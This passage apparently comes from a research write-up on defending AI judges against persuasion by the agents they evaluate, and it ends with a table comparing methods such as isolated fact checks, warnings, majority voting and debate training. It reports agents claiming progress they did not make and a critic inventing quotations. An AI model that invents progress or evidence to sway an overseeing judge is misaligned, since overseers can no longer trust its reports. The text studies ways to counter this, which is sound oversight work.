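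A critic then attacks the step from those facts to the conclusion. It might object that the database password expired on 28 February, so the script would have stopped before it read any dates. This objection is also a factual claim, so the critic has to attach a locator for the login record. A program fetches the record, and an isolated check tests whether the record supports the objection. The final judge reads the agent's argument, the objection and the facts that passed.

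This would stop a critic from inventing quotations, which DeepMind's critic did with the weakened judge. It would also give the system another source of claims, since neither the agent's report nor a rubric written beforehand is likely to mention the password. A persuasive agent or critic could still mislead the final judge when it weighs the explanations. None of these experiments tested the combination, so we don't know whether it would help.

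For a design choice, the checks can cover prices, measured speeds and stated requirements, while the critic argues for an option that the agent rejected. A mathematical proof has fewer outside facts to check, so the judge depends more on the critic to find any faulty step.

### The methods compared

The benefits in the table come from different tasks and measures, so they can't rank the methods.

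| Method | What the judge sees | What the developer removes or adds | Measured benefit | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the reasoning | Actions and observations | Removes the reasoning | Rewritten reasoning can't change the verdict | Up to about 13 points of recall | Work that is clear without an explanation |
| Isolated checks | One claim and its evidence | Removes the account, adds a locator | F1 0.03 higher than with no check, in SAURON | About 50% more per run | Facts with a retrievable source |
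| Warning | The full record | Adds an instruction | Rise from invented progress cut from 27 to 18 points (GPT-4o) and from 7.5 to 3 (o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4) | Lower recall | Agent runs with a judge that already resists persuasion |
| Key-point rubric | The full record | Adds a list of requirements | Smaller rises for some judges | Extra model output, and possibly lower recall | Tasks with explicit requirements |
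| Majority voting | The full record | Adds repeated verdicts | Relative rise cut from 93% to 84% (GPT-4o) | 32 verdicts instead of four | Cases where verdicts vary between calls |
| Longer reasoning | The full record | Adds reasoning before the verdict | Effect of invented progress cut from 36% to 22% (Claude Sonnet 4) | Up to eight times the reasoning limit | Records that take several steps to check |
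| Training on misleading examples | Question, reference and response | Adds 20,000 failing examples | Average false acceptance of empty responses cut from 1.1% to 0.1% | Labelled data and fine-tuning | Answers with a reference |
| A critic without training | Problem, answer and critique | Adds an opponent | False acceptance 7.3 to 10.0 points lower in three of five pairings | At least one more model call per answer | Code and puzzles, if the critic is better than the judge |
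| Debate training | Problem, solution and critique | Adds an opponent that learns | Peak accuracy of 74.7% instead of 72.6%, with no later fall | More training steps, and a word limit on critiques | Mathematics so far, perhaps other arguments |
| Isolated checks with debate | Argument, objections and checked facts | Adds an opponent, removes unsupported facts | Not tested | The cost of both methods | Diagnoses and design choices |
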